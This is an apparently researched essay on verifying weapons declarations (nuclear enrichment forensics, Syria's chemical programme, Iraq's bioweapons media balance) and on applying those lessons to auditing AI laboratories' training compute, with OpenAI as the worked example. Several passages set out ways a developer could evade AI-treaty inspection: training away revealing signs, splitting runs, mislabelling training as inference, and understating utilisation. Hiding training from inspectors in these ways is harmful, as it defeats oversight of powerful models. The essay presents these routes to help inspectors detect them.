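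| Uranium in the pipe | Heat given off by the gasket on crystallising |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 joules per gram |
| 5 per cent uranium-235, typical reactor fuel | 20.5 |
| 20 per cent, the lower limit for highly enriched uranium | 22.9 |
| 90 per cent, weapons grade | 27.3 |

With 10 to 20 measurements at each dose, the researchers could distinguish all four values. Variation between samples would produce such differences less than one time in a thousand. Most of the error came from variation in the plastic before irradiation. They estimated the method's sensitivity at better than one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium.

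A single gasket cannot show what a plant made, however. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent does as much damage as about 280 times the quantity enriched to 5 per cent. If a weapon takes 24 kg, the damage from one weapon's worth of uranium could also have come from nearly 7 tonnes of reactor fuel. To decide between them, inspectors could ask where the fuel had gone, or take a second gasket from another point in the plant, where the damage would differ between the two cases. With more gaskets they could separate more production campaigns.

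The researchers also found a possible defence against forgery. They cut the plastic into slices about one micrometre thick and measured the damage at each depth. Alpha particles from uranium stop after about 20 micrometres, whereas gamma rays, for instance, would damage the gasket more evenly. Inspectors can also compare the damaged layer with the undamaged plastic beneath it, which has the same manufacturing history.

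All these samples came from a laboratory. In a real plant, inspectors would need to know the pipe layout, and a replacement gasket would show only what had passed through since its installation.

For plutonium, *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) describes a program that analyses nuclear waste, the kind of evidence that North Korea had withheld. The program predicts the isotope ratios that many possible fuel histories would leave in the waste, and gives more weight to histories whose predictions are close to the measured ratios. It estimates how heavily the fuel was irradiated and how long ago it was removed from the reactor, among other things. In 600 simulated tests with three types of reactor, one of them modelled on the Yongbyon reactor, it identified the wrong type once and was inconclusive once.

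The researchers had no measurements from real waste. They assumed an error of 10 per cent for each ratio and generated the test data with the same kind of model that the program used to interpret them, which probably made the task easier. They also tried the method on mixtures of waste from two batches of fuel, but acknowledged that real tanks would contain waste from more than two batches. An inspector can use either method only if the state lets her take a sample or someone else obtains one.

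### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. The treaty requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*) and 41 facilities at 23 sites (the blog Al-Bab, *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks*, 2025). In 2014 the OPCW coordinated an international operation to remove the declared chemicals from Syria. It verified the destruction only of what Syria had declared, but some people concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

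The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team spent the following decade examining the list. Assad's government acknowledged that its first version had been incomplete and amended it repeatedly. Some of the omissions may have been honest mistakes, but suspicion of deliberate concealment grew. The team raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. In December 2024, days after Assad's government fell, the OPCW (2024) described two concerns behind the rest. Syria might have left significant amounts of chemical weapons off the list, which put the opening stock of the material balance in doubt. Inspectors also could not verify what had happened to some of the weapons Syria did list, which put the losses in doubt.

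The treaty has a procedure for states that do not correct their declarations. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still held and the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, and to resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's full membership suspended some of its rights and privileges. That was a mild penalty for a government accused of chemical attacks, and the 19 issues stayed open. Letting states amend their declarations encourages honest correction, but it also allows a dishonest government to admit only what inspectors have already found.

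### What inspectors found after December 2024

The new authorities in Damascus inherited the old declaration and the duty to correct it. They let in OPCW inspectors, who began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others where chemical weapons work might have taken place. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations. At least four of these might belong in the declaration, but the teams still had to establish what had happened there, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

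Some of the evidence was chemical residue. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples from January 2026 contained a second agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentions evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a site Syria had never declared.

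In May 2026 a team in Syria's northern coastal and central areas found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria counted more than 70 munitions, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). Syrian officials also listed raw ingredients for sarin, and hexamine, a stabiliser Assad's forces had used to make it. UN News' *Syria*, an account of the Security Council debate that followed, reported that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. France's representative thought the find was only beginning to reveal the hidden programme. Russia's representative questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and accused it of having compromised itself long ago. But Syria has since listed hidden munitions itself, which makes the discovery hard to dispute.

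Syria submitted three amendments in June, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that they added a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used in making nerve agents, and empty munitions, ThePrint reported. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights (Qatar News Agency, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*). Members had originally required Syria to complete all the steps demanded in 2020 first, but in November 2025 they allowed the council to take partial progress into account. The council thus rewarded Syria's cooperation while its declaration was still incomplete.

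In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Defence24 notes were unfilled. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), an Arabic report on the OPCW's annual conference. At the same conference Syria was still asking for a timetable to complete the inspections and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

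### Why contradicting a list is easier than completing it

Both governments wrote their own declarations and for years controlled where inspectors could go, but they could not remove every trace of production. North Korea handed over the samples that contradicted its account, and Assad's officials left barrels in the ground and munitions in places that the next government could search.

One reliable sample can show that a list is wrong, but to complete the list, inspectors have to account for everything, and a visit that finds nothing rules out only one place. In March 2026, more than twelve years after Syria's initial declaration, the OPCW (2026) reported that it had started a full reassessment of the Syrian programme, including a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. It will probably need documents that record totals, like the registers in South Africa, but Syria's foreign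 minister has warned that Assad's government hid or destroyed some of its records. Physical evidence can disappear too. After Syria reported a site near Aleppo to the OPCW, 75 undeclared cylinders went missing from it, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

A government that hides AI models would leave less physical evidence. Training leaves nothing like americium in the chips. The electricity turns into heat, later work overwrites the memory, and the developer can use the same machines to serve customers the next day. Chips do wear with use, so an engineer might be able to estimate how hard one had worked. But as with the single gasket, the evidence would be ambiguous, because one large training run could cause the same wear as many small ones, or as years of answering users' questions. It is hard to see what second sample would distinguish them. Other people may hold traces, such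 as the power company's meter readings, but those are records rather than physical evidence, and they exist only if somebody kept them.

The weights of a declared model might be more revealing, as North Korea's declared plutonium was. Suppose a state lists a model as finished in March 2025, with no later training, and inspectors run it without internet access. If it gives detailed and correct accounts of unforeseeable events from that autumn, the entry is false. If it reproduces unusual patterns in another model's outputs, its developer may have trained it on those outputs, and inspectors could check whether the other model has been declared. This would be weaker evidence than knowledge of later events, because such patterns can also come from text that other people have published. North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays, but a developer who expected these tests could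 try to train the signs away.

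## Iraq's biological weapons and the smallpox virus: inventories of things that can be regrown

Model weights resemble bacteria more than plutonium in one respect, which is that a small remainder is enough to restore the whole stock. A state that destroys its plutonium must make or buy more to replace it, but a laboratory that destroys a thousand copies of a model and keeps one has lost nothing. Bacteria that double every hour multiply about a millionfold in 20 hours (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), as long as their food lasts. A state that pours away thousands of litres of anthrax in front of inspectors but keeps a vial of seed culture can therefore restore the stock, so inspectors who count litres learn little about what the state could have a few months later.

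Bacteria, unlike files, do need feeding, and this gave inspectors in Iraq something to measure.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of bacterial food

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. It created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. On 18 April Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. It later said that it had held 157 filled bombs, 25 filled missile warheads and several thousand litres of unloaded agent at the time. That August it admitted to a small research programme on three bacteria, in which it said ten people had written ten papers. It kept to this account for almost four years.

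UNSCOM had found no weapons that contradicted this, so it looked at what a weapons programme would have had to buy, including growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. In autumn 1994, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a balance of the equipment and media Iraq had acquired. According to a later United Nations document, Iraq's former suppliers were one source of evidence. UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of media in 1988.

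Iraq said that the media were for diagnostic tests in hospitals, and that someone had ordered the wrong amount in the wrong packaging. UNSCOM rebutted this in a report that the United Nations published in April 1995. All of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. Hospitals normally receive media in packs of 1 kg or less, because an opened pack spoils quickly, but these had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health kept buying small packs through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two media only months after another state agency had imported 2¼ tonnes of them.

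Inspectors found 22 of the 39 tonnes in storage. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals and that rioters there had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals, although Iraq still had plenty. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

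UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the growth media to make biological weapons agents. It did not need precise measurements to reach this conclusion, because the amount in question would have supplied hospitals for two centuries, which was too much to explain as a weighing error or clerical mistake. In South Africa, by contrast, the uranium discrepancy was smaller than the measurement error.

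### Five "full, final and complete" disclosures

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but still denied having put them into weapons. It then drafted a new written declaration. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM's experts suspected that Iraq had adjusted the draft's production figures to account for the missing growth media. They advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August.

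Three days later Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the weapons programmes for much of their existence. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the new declaration, blamed him for the concealment, and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

UNSCOM's chairman complained publicly on 20 August that he had still not received any documents. As his team was preparing to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested that they stop at Hussein Kamel's farm on the way. In a locked chicken house there, they found boxes holding more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and computer disks. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme. Iraq had always said that it destroyed all such records in 1991. UNSCOM still doubted that it had received everything, because many production records were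 missing, as were the archives of the defence ministry and the military industries' headquarters.

The Security Council had demanded "full, final and complete disclosure", and Iraq gave each new version that title.

| Date | What Iraq declared | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | A small research programme | Iraq abandoned this account in July 1995 |
| March 1995 | The same, with the growth media intended for hospitals | Iraq abandoned this account in July 1995 |
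| August 1995 | Large-scale production of two agents, but no weapons | Iraq withdrew it after 13 days |
| June 1996 | Production of several agents, and filled weapons | UNSCOM rejected it |
| September 1997 | A revised version of the same account | UNSCOM rejected it |

Iraq admitted producing biological agents when it could no longer explain the growth media, five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected. His defection led Iraq to admit to the weapons and turn over the documents.

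### Estimates based on estimates

UNSCOM then tried and failed to establish a complete balance for the programme. It explained why in a report circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

By this time Iraq said it had used about 13 tonnes of the four main media to produce agents. If that is roughly right, most of the 17 tonnes missing in 1995 had been used to make bacteria and toxin years earlier. But Iraq had no records of how much media it had used, so it estimated how much agent it had made and calculated the media required. Its estimate of the agent rested on one report written in 1990 at Al Hakam, the main production plant.

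Peptone, one of the four media, shows how little such a balance can prove. Iraq declared that it had bought 1,500 kg, used 45 kg for weapons, lost 705 kg and had 750 kg left in 1991. These figures add up exactly, which is suspicious for material handled in bulk. Iraq said most of the 705 kg was stolen from a school that the programme used during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the theft never happened and thought Iraq had chosen the figure for losses to bring the balance to zero.

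UNSCOM made its own estimate. It knew of at least one further order, for 100 kg. It had supervised the destruction of the leftover media in 1996, but many containers were already open or had the wrong labels, so the amount of peptone destroyed was somewhere between 200 and 470 kg. Taking the higher figure and disregarding the theft gives:

1,600 kg − 45 kg − 470 kg = 1,085 kg

This is close to the minimum of 1,100 kg that UNSCOM reported as unaccounted for. With the lower figure, the gap would be 1,355 kg.

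At least 2,160 kg of the four growth media was missing, about 7 per cent of what Iraq had declared. The missing yeast extract alone would have been enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, more than three times the declared production. The yield from a kilogram of media also varies, from a great deal of agent to a failed batch. Iraq declared more failed batches than UNSCOM found credible, and it reported acceptable toxin levels from one broth used at half the recommended strength.

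Production capacity didn't narrow the range much either. UNSCOM calculated that the fermenters at Al Hakam could have produced about 82,000 litres of concentrated agent a year. Iraq declared roughly 14,400 litres for 1990, the plant's busiest year. Iraq said fermenters had stood idle for lack of spare parts, but UNSCOM had evidence that parts were available. Without operating records like South Africa's, UNSCOM was left with an upper limit nearly six times the declared output.

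These calculations could not reveal a hidden seed culture, because a vial takes too little growth medium to leave a noticeable gap. Iraq's list of strains was also incomplete. It named one strain of anthrax, obtained in 1989, although a scientist in the programme had tried to get others abroad the year before. It left out the fungi and viruses, and some strains collected within Iraq.

### Why UNSCOM kept the file open

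Iraq said that it had destroyed all its biological weapons and agents in the summer of 1991. It had done so in secret and without proper records, although the Security Council required international supervision. The figure of 157 bombs came from a few pages of an army officer's diary. Inspectors found living spores at a site where Iraq said it had dumped anthrax after killing it. In 1992 Iraq showed UNSCOM the wreckage of what it called 45 chemical warheads. It had planted about 25 nose cones there to make up the number. The missing 25 were biological warheads that it was not yet ready to admit to.

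UNSCOM therefore could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed everything or only enough to make the claim plausible. Iraq had kept Al Hakam, its specialists and some of its media until 1995, passing Al Hakam off as a civilian plant that made protein from microbes. It never produced an order ending the programme, and it tended to release documents only once it knew inspectors already had the information. When international experts reviewed Iraq's latest disclosure in July 1998, they could not verify any part of the balance for weapons, agents or media.

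The following month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that it still held prohibited items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused. Iraq controlled the most important information, so UNSCOM thought that reversing the burden of proof would create a high risk of serious error. On 5 August Iraq stopped cooperating with the verification work, and inspections ended in December.

These were good reasons not to certify the declaration, but much weaker grounds for believing that Iraq had a stockpile. UNSCOM itself wrote that it had no information on whether Iraq had kept the missing media or used them.

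### From "unaccounted for" to "stored"

A National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, blurred that distinction. In a passage quoted in a later congressional report, it stated that UNSCOM's accounting had left the nature and amounts of Iraq's "stored BW material" unresolved. The accounting had not established that any such material was in storage. The estimate also cited UNSCOM's view that Iraq might have produced two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it declared. Even that would not show that Iraq still had any, because it could have destroyed everything it produced.

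An analyst who infers a present stock from missing media has to assume that Iraq made agent from the media, that this agent escaped destruction in 1991, and that Iraq still had it in usable form. If she thinks each step is 60 per cent likely, given the one before, the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. These percentages are invented, but UNSCOM's evidence was strongest on the first step and had little bearing on the last.

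UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, dated 6 March 2003, two weeks before the American-led invasion, grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and suggested how Iraq could resolve each one. It said that one of UNSCOM's major problems had been the difficulty of quantifying what Iraq destroyed in 1991.

The United States then sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, as Charles Duelfer recounts in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. Duelfer had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman before he took charge of the investigation. He told a Senate committee on 6 October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

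UNSCOM may nevertheless have been right to disbelieve Iraq's account of its production. A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had made far more anthrax than it declared, and had used about 550 kg of the "lost" peptone to make it. This is one person's claim, but it fits UNSCOM's doubts about the theft. If it is true, the missing peptone was evidence of undeclared production before the war, and the anthrax no longer existed when governments argued over it in 2003.

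Another part of the uncertainty came from the scientists' fear of Saddam. Rihab Taha, a leading scientist in the programme, told American interrogators that her team had dumped its anthrax close to one of his palaces in 1991. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the team never told the UN inspectors because it was afraid of angering him. Telling them might have removed one reason for suspicion.

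The Iraq Survey Group had far better access than UNSCOM, since Iraq was under occupation and many of its scientists were in custody. Even so, on smallpox it could say only that it had found no conclusive evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired stocks. It also learned that Iraq had researched making its own growth media in the 1990s to get around sanctions. UNSCOM had called the quantity imported the only fixed point in its media balance, and inspectors would have lost that too if a programme had made its own media. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, suggested that the inspectors' methods might never have resolved some of the remaining uncertainties.

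### Smallpox and the forgotten vials

Iraq concealed its programme on purpose, but the World Health Organization's (WHO) list of laboratories that held the smallpox virus was still incomplete even though most of them were not trying to hide it.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A year later a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of the disease after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Dozens of laboratories had reported holding the virus in the mid-1970s, and by the time she died the WHO was already urging laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to one of a few approved centres. South Africa destroyed its collection in December 1983, which left two official repositories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow whose collection Russia moved to Siberia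 in 1994.

WHO teams inspect the two repositories regularly. The WHO relied mainly on what all the other laboratories reported. It could not have calculated how much virus should exist, because laboratories grew it in hens' eggs and cell cultures that they also used for many other viruses.

On 1 July 2014, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff were clearing out a cold-storage room at their laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move. In a cardboard box they found old glass vials, six of them labelled "variola", the scientific name for smallpox virus. The CDC announced the discovery a week later and said the vials appeared to date from the 1950s. It found smallpox DNA in all six, and the virus from two of them still grew in cell culture. The FDA eventually counted 327 vials in the room, some labelled as dengue, influenza and other agents.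 The CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 while WHO representatives watched.

The United States had held undeclared smallpox virus for three decades while running one of the two official repositories. There is no sign that anyone meant to hide it. The person who filled the vials, and could have reported them, had probably left long before the WHO began asking, and the FDA had taken over the laboratory from the National Institutes of Health in 1972. Staff found the vials because they were moving out, not because of an inspection or audit.

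### Two lessons to test on AI

UNSCOM's work on growth media suggests that inspectors could use figures on computing, the main input to AI training, to expose a false account of which models a laboratory has trained, but not to deduce which models it still has. A developer who claimed to have deleted a model before the treaty took effect would be in Iraq's position after the summer of 1991, unable to prove the claim even if it was true. The drafters could reduce this problem by forbidding parties, from the day they sign, to delete any model above the threshold until inspectors have recorded it.

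The second lesson is that honest parties will also leave things out. An old checkpoint's name may mean something only to the person who chose it, who may since have changed jobs. If a treaty treated every late entry as a violation, staff who found an old model would have a reason to keep quiet about it, as Taha's team did. A period for penalty-free corrections would help, though it would be as open to abuse as Syria's right to amend its list. Inspectors could at least check whether a party reported an omission before outsiders found evidence of it. Iraq usually corrected its declarations after UNSCOM had obtained the evidence, whereas the FDA reported its vials before anyone outside knew they existed.

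## OpenAI: reconstructing a laboratory's training history from its computing

Inspectors used the equipment and records of South Africa's enrichment plant to work out how much it could have produced, and they could try to do the same for an AI laboratory. OpenAI is a good test case because it has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres for three successive years, which none of its main rivals has done. No treaty inspector has examined its records, so outsiders depend on the firm's own statements, leaked documents and press reports. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development.

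The calculation starts with the computing that the laboratory's chips could have done:

number of chips × top speed × time in use × utilisation = computing done

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Inspectors can check the number of chips against the data centres' power use and the laboratory's bills from cloud companies. They then subtract from the total computing every use that the laboratory can explain, such as declared training, experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

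### What a gap of 1 per cent could hide

Imagine a laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Each chip has a top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, and the laboratory runs them all for a year at 40 per cent utilisation:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 = about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If the laboratory can explain 99 per cent of this computing, 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain unexplained. That is too little for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the thresholds that McKernon and colleagues proposed, but enough for twelve runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

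Inspectors would struggle to estimate the total to within 1 per cent. If they know only that utilisation was between 35 and 45 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.41 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a difference of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory that achieved 45 per cent and reported 35 could therefore hide three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, even if it declared all its chips. Inspectors could make this harder by timing one of the laboratory's own training programs on the same machines.

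Outsiders usually have to allow for a wider range of utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main training runs of two Chinese firms, whose chips have the H100's top speed but slower memory and connections. In the example, that range would leave 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in doubt. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. They gave 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

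As data centres grow, the same percentage gap also leaves room for more undeclared training. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month, each as large as the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One per cent of the site's annual capacity would be enough for more than two such runs.

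### OpenAI's chips, power and bills

OpenAI uses many types of chip, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses its capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined top speed. The last column below is the power divided by the chips, and is approximate because OpenAI rounded its power figures.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents (estimate) | Power for each |
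|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Newer chips do more computing for the same electricity, so an electricity meter is of limited use to an inspector who does not know which chips are in the building. Applying the 2023 ratio of computing to power to OpenAI's 2025 power capacity would give about 980,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 700,000 too low. Epoch AI had to assume a mix of chips, and its 90 per cent confidence interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a range about nine times OpenAI's entire capacity in 2023.

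Spending provides a second estimate of OpenAI's chip count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 an hour for an H100, this would pay for 8 billion chip-hours, or about 913,000 chips running all year. The capacity figures give an average of about 900,000 for 2025, assuming capacity grew at a constant percentage rate. The match is partly luck, because the spending estimate depends on the assumed price. At $1.50 an hour, the same spending would have paid for 1.2 million chips, and at $3 for only 610,000.

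Agreement between the two methods would not prove that OpenAI had disclosed everything, because a firm could hide a data centre by leaving it out of both its power total and its accounts. But OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other companies. Inspectors could ask those suppliers for their invoices, much as UNSCOM turned to the companies that had sold Iraq its growth media.

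Inspectors would also have to decide whose computing to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and this work is presumably missing from OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that including it might raise the total by about 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most. If inspectors drew up a balance for each firm, OpenAI and Microsoft could each attribute an unexplained training run to the other. Drawing up a balance for each data centre would avoid this.

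### Most of the computing went into something else

Inspectors would next have to subtract the known uses, for which the public record is much worse. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors and that journalists had seen. The documents showed spending of $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI also reported $1 billion for research computing, but it had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the full cost for 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training from research, so Epoch AI added the two, for a total of $5 billion.

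Only about $500 million of this went into the final training of the models that OpenAI released. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough because the documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast, and because Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs.

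Denain and Wu later checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had published their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Firm | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |

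The shares are of spending, and the split in FLOP is probably less extreme. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, so a dollar spent on research usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

Even so, the remainder is large enough to hide many large training runs. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for about 24 of them. There is no reason to think that OpenAI carried out such runs in 2024, and the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. But the public figures could not rule them out. Like depleted uranium in South Africa's uranium balance, experiments make up most of the total, so a small percentage error in estimating them could amount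 to several large models.

The computing used to train released models is also hard to subtract. One example is GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI used satellite images and a third party's estimate to estimate that the cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, and it estimated that the training run lasted between 90 and 165 days. At 30 per cent utilisation, the two low figures give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the two high figures give 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the difference between them is more than the computing needed for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

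A newer model can take less computing to train than an older one. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training took less than that of GPT-4.5, which came out earlier. Including experiments, GPT-5's development probably took more.

Several new totals are available for 2025, but no comparable breakdown. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which would put R&D at about $8 billion of the reported $16 billion. An earlier projection was about $9 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays audited figures from the Financial Times, including about $19 billion for research and development, but that sum is of little use for the balance because it covers more than computing. In March 2026, Denain and Wu were still using the 2024 breakdown for OpenAI.

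One can at least estimate the size of the problem for 2025. Half of 900,000 H100-equivalents, running all year at 30 per cent utilisation, would do about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of research and training. An error of 25 per cent in the number of chips, about what Epoch AI's confidence interval allows, would change that total by about 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Published accounts would not be enough to reconstruct OpenAI's training history. In October 2026 Anthropic, the rival laboratory that makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its sale of shares, which reported spending of $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. The prospectus describes computing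 as a single resource shared across the firm and does not explain how Anthropic divides it, so an inspector could not tell how much of the $5.93 billion had paid for training models and how much for Anthropic's staff to use Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, so OpenAI's prospectus is not yet available.

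### What job logs would add

Large computing clusters use software to assign chips to jobs. The software's logs can show which program ran on which chips, who started it, and when it began and ended. With access to these logs, inspectors could add up the chip-hours of every job and compare the total with the hours the chips were available. They could look up when chips had been idle or broken, and would no longer have to guess how computing was divided between research and customers. If the software also recorded how fast each job ran, inspectors could use measured utilisation instead of an assumed figure.

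The logs would be most useful for sorting jobs by size. In the example of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the entire cluster for 29 days. Nobody could mistake that for a routine experiment, and the laboratory would have to name the resulting model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 1,000 of the chips for the same period. A big laboratory might do many experiments of that size in a year, and inspectors could not investigate them all in depth.

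A laboratory might try to disguise a large training run as a series of small ones. Each job would then have to load the weights that the previous job had saved, so inspectors would look for jobs that continued earlier ones. The laboratory might also record training as serving customers. Network records could help to distinguish the two, because chips that are training one model constantly exchange data, whereas copies of a finished model can answer different customers without exchanging any.

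The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear, however. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate answers to be scored. Laboratories also use finished models to write training data for new ones. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, on releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, called it the first model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models. An inspector who found a million chip-hours of inference in the logs would need to know how the output was used to tell whether it contributed to training.

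With complete logs, inspectors could reasonably conclude that no run above a certain size was missing from a given cluster and period. They could not conclude this for years whose logs the laboratory had deleted, and they could not determine from the balance alone whether the surviving logs were genuine.

### The models of 2026

Outsiders know less about recent models than about older ones. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on the training compute of closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) from early 2025 onwards. There seems to be no well-supported public estimate for GPT-6 Astra or any other closed model released in 2026.

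OpenAI did reveal one number needed for such an estimate, the number of chips. It said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* adds that the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, which is newer and faster than the H100. But Axios' report of the launch gave neither the length of the run nor the chips' utilisation.

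Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical cluster of Grace Blackwell chips. At the speed assumed there and 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. The same article called xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run to date. At that rate, Astra's run would have been smaller than Grok 4's if it lasted one month, and more than three times as large if it lasted four.

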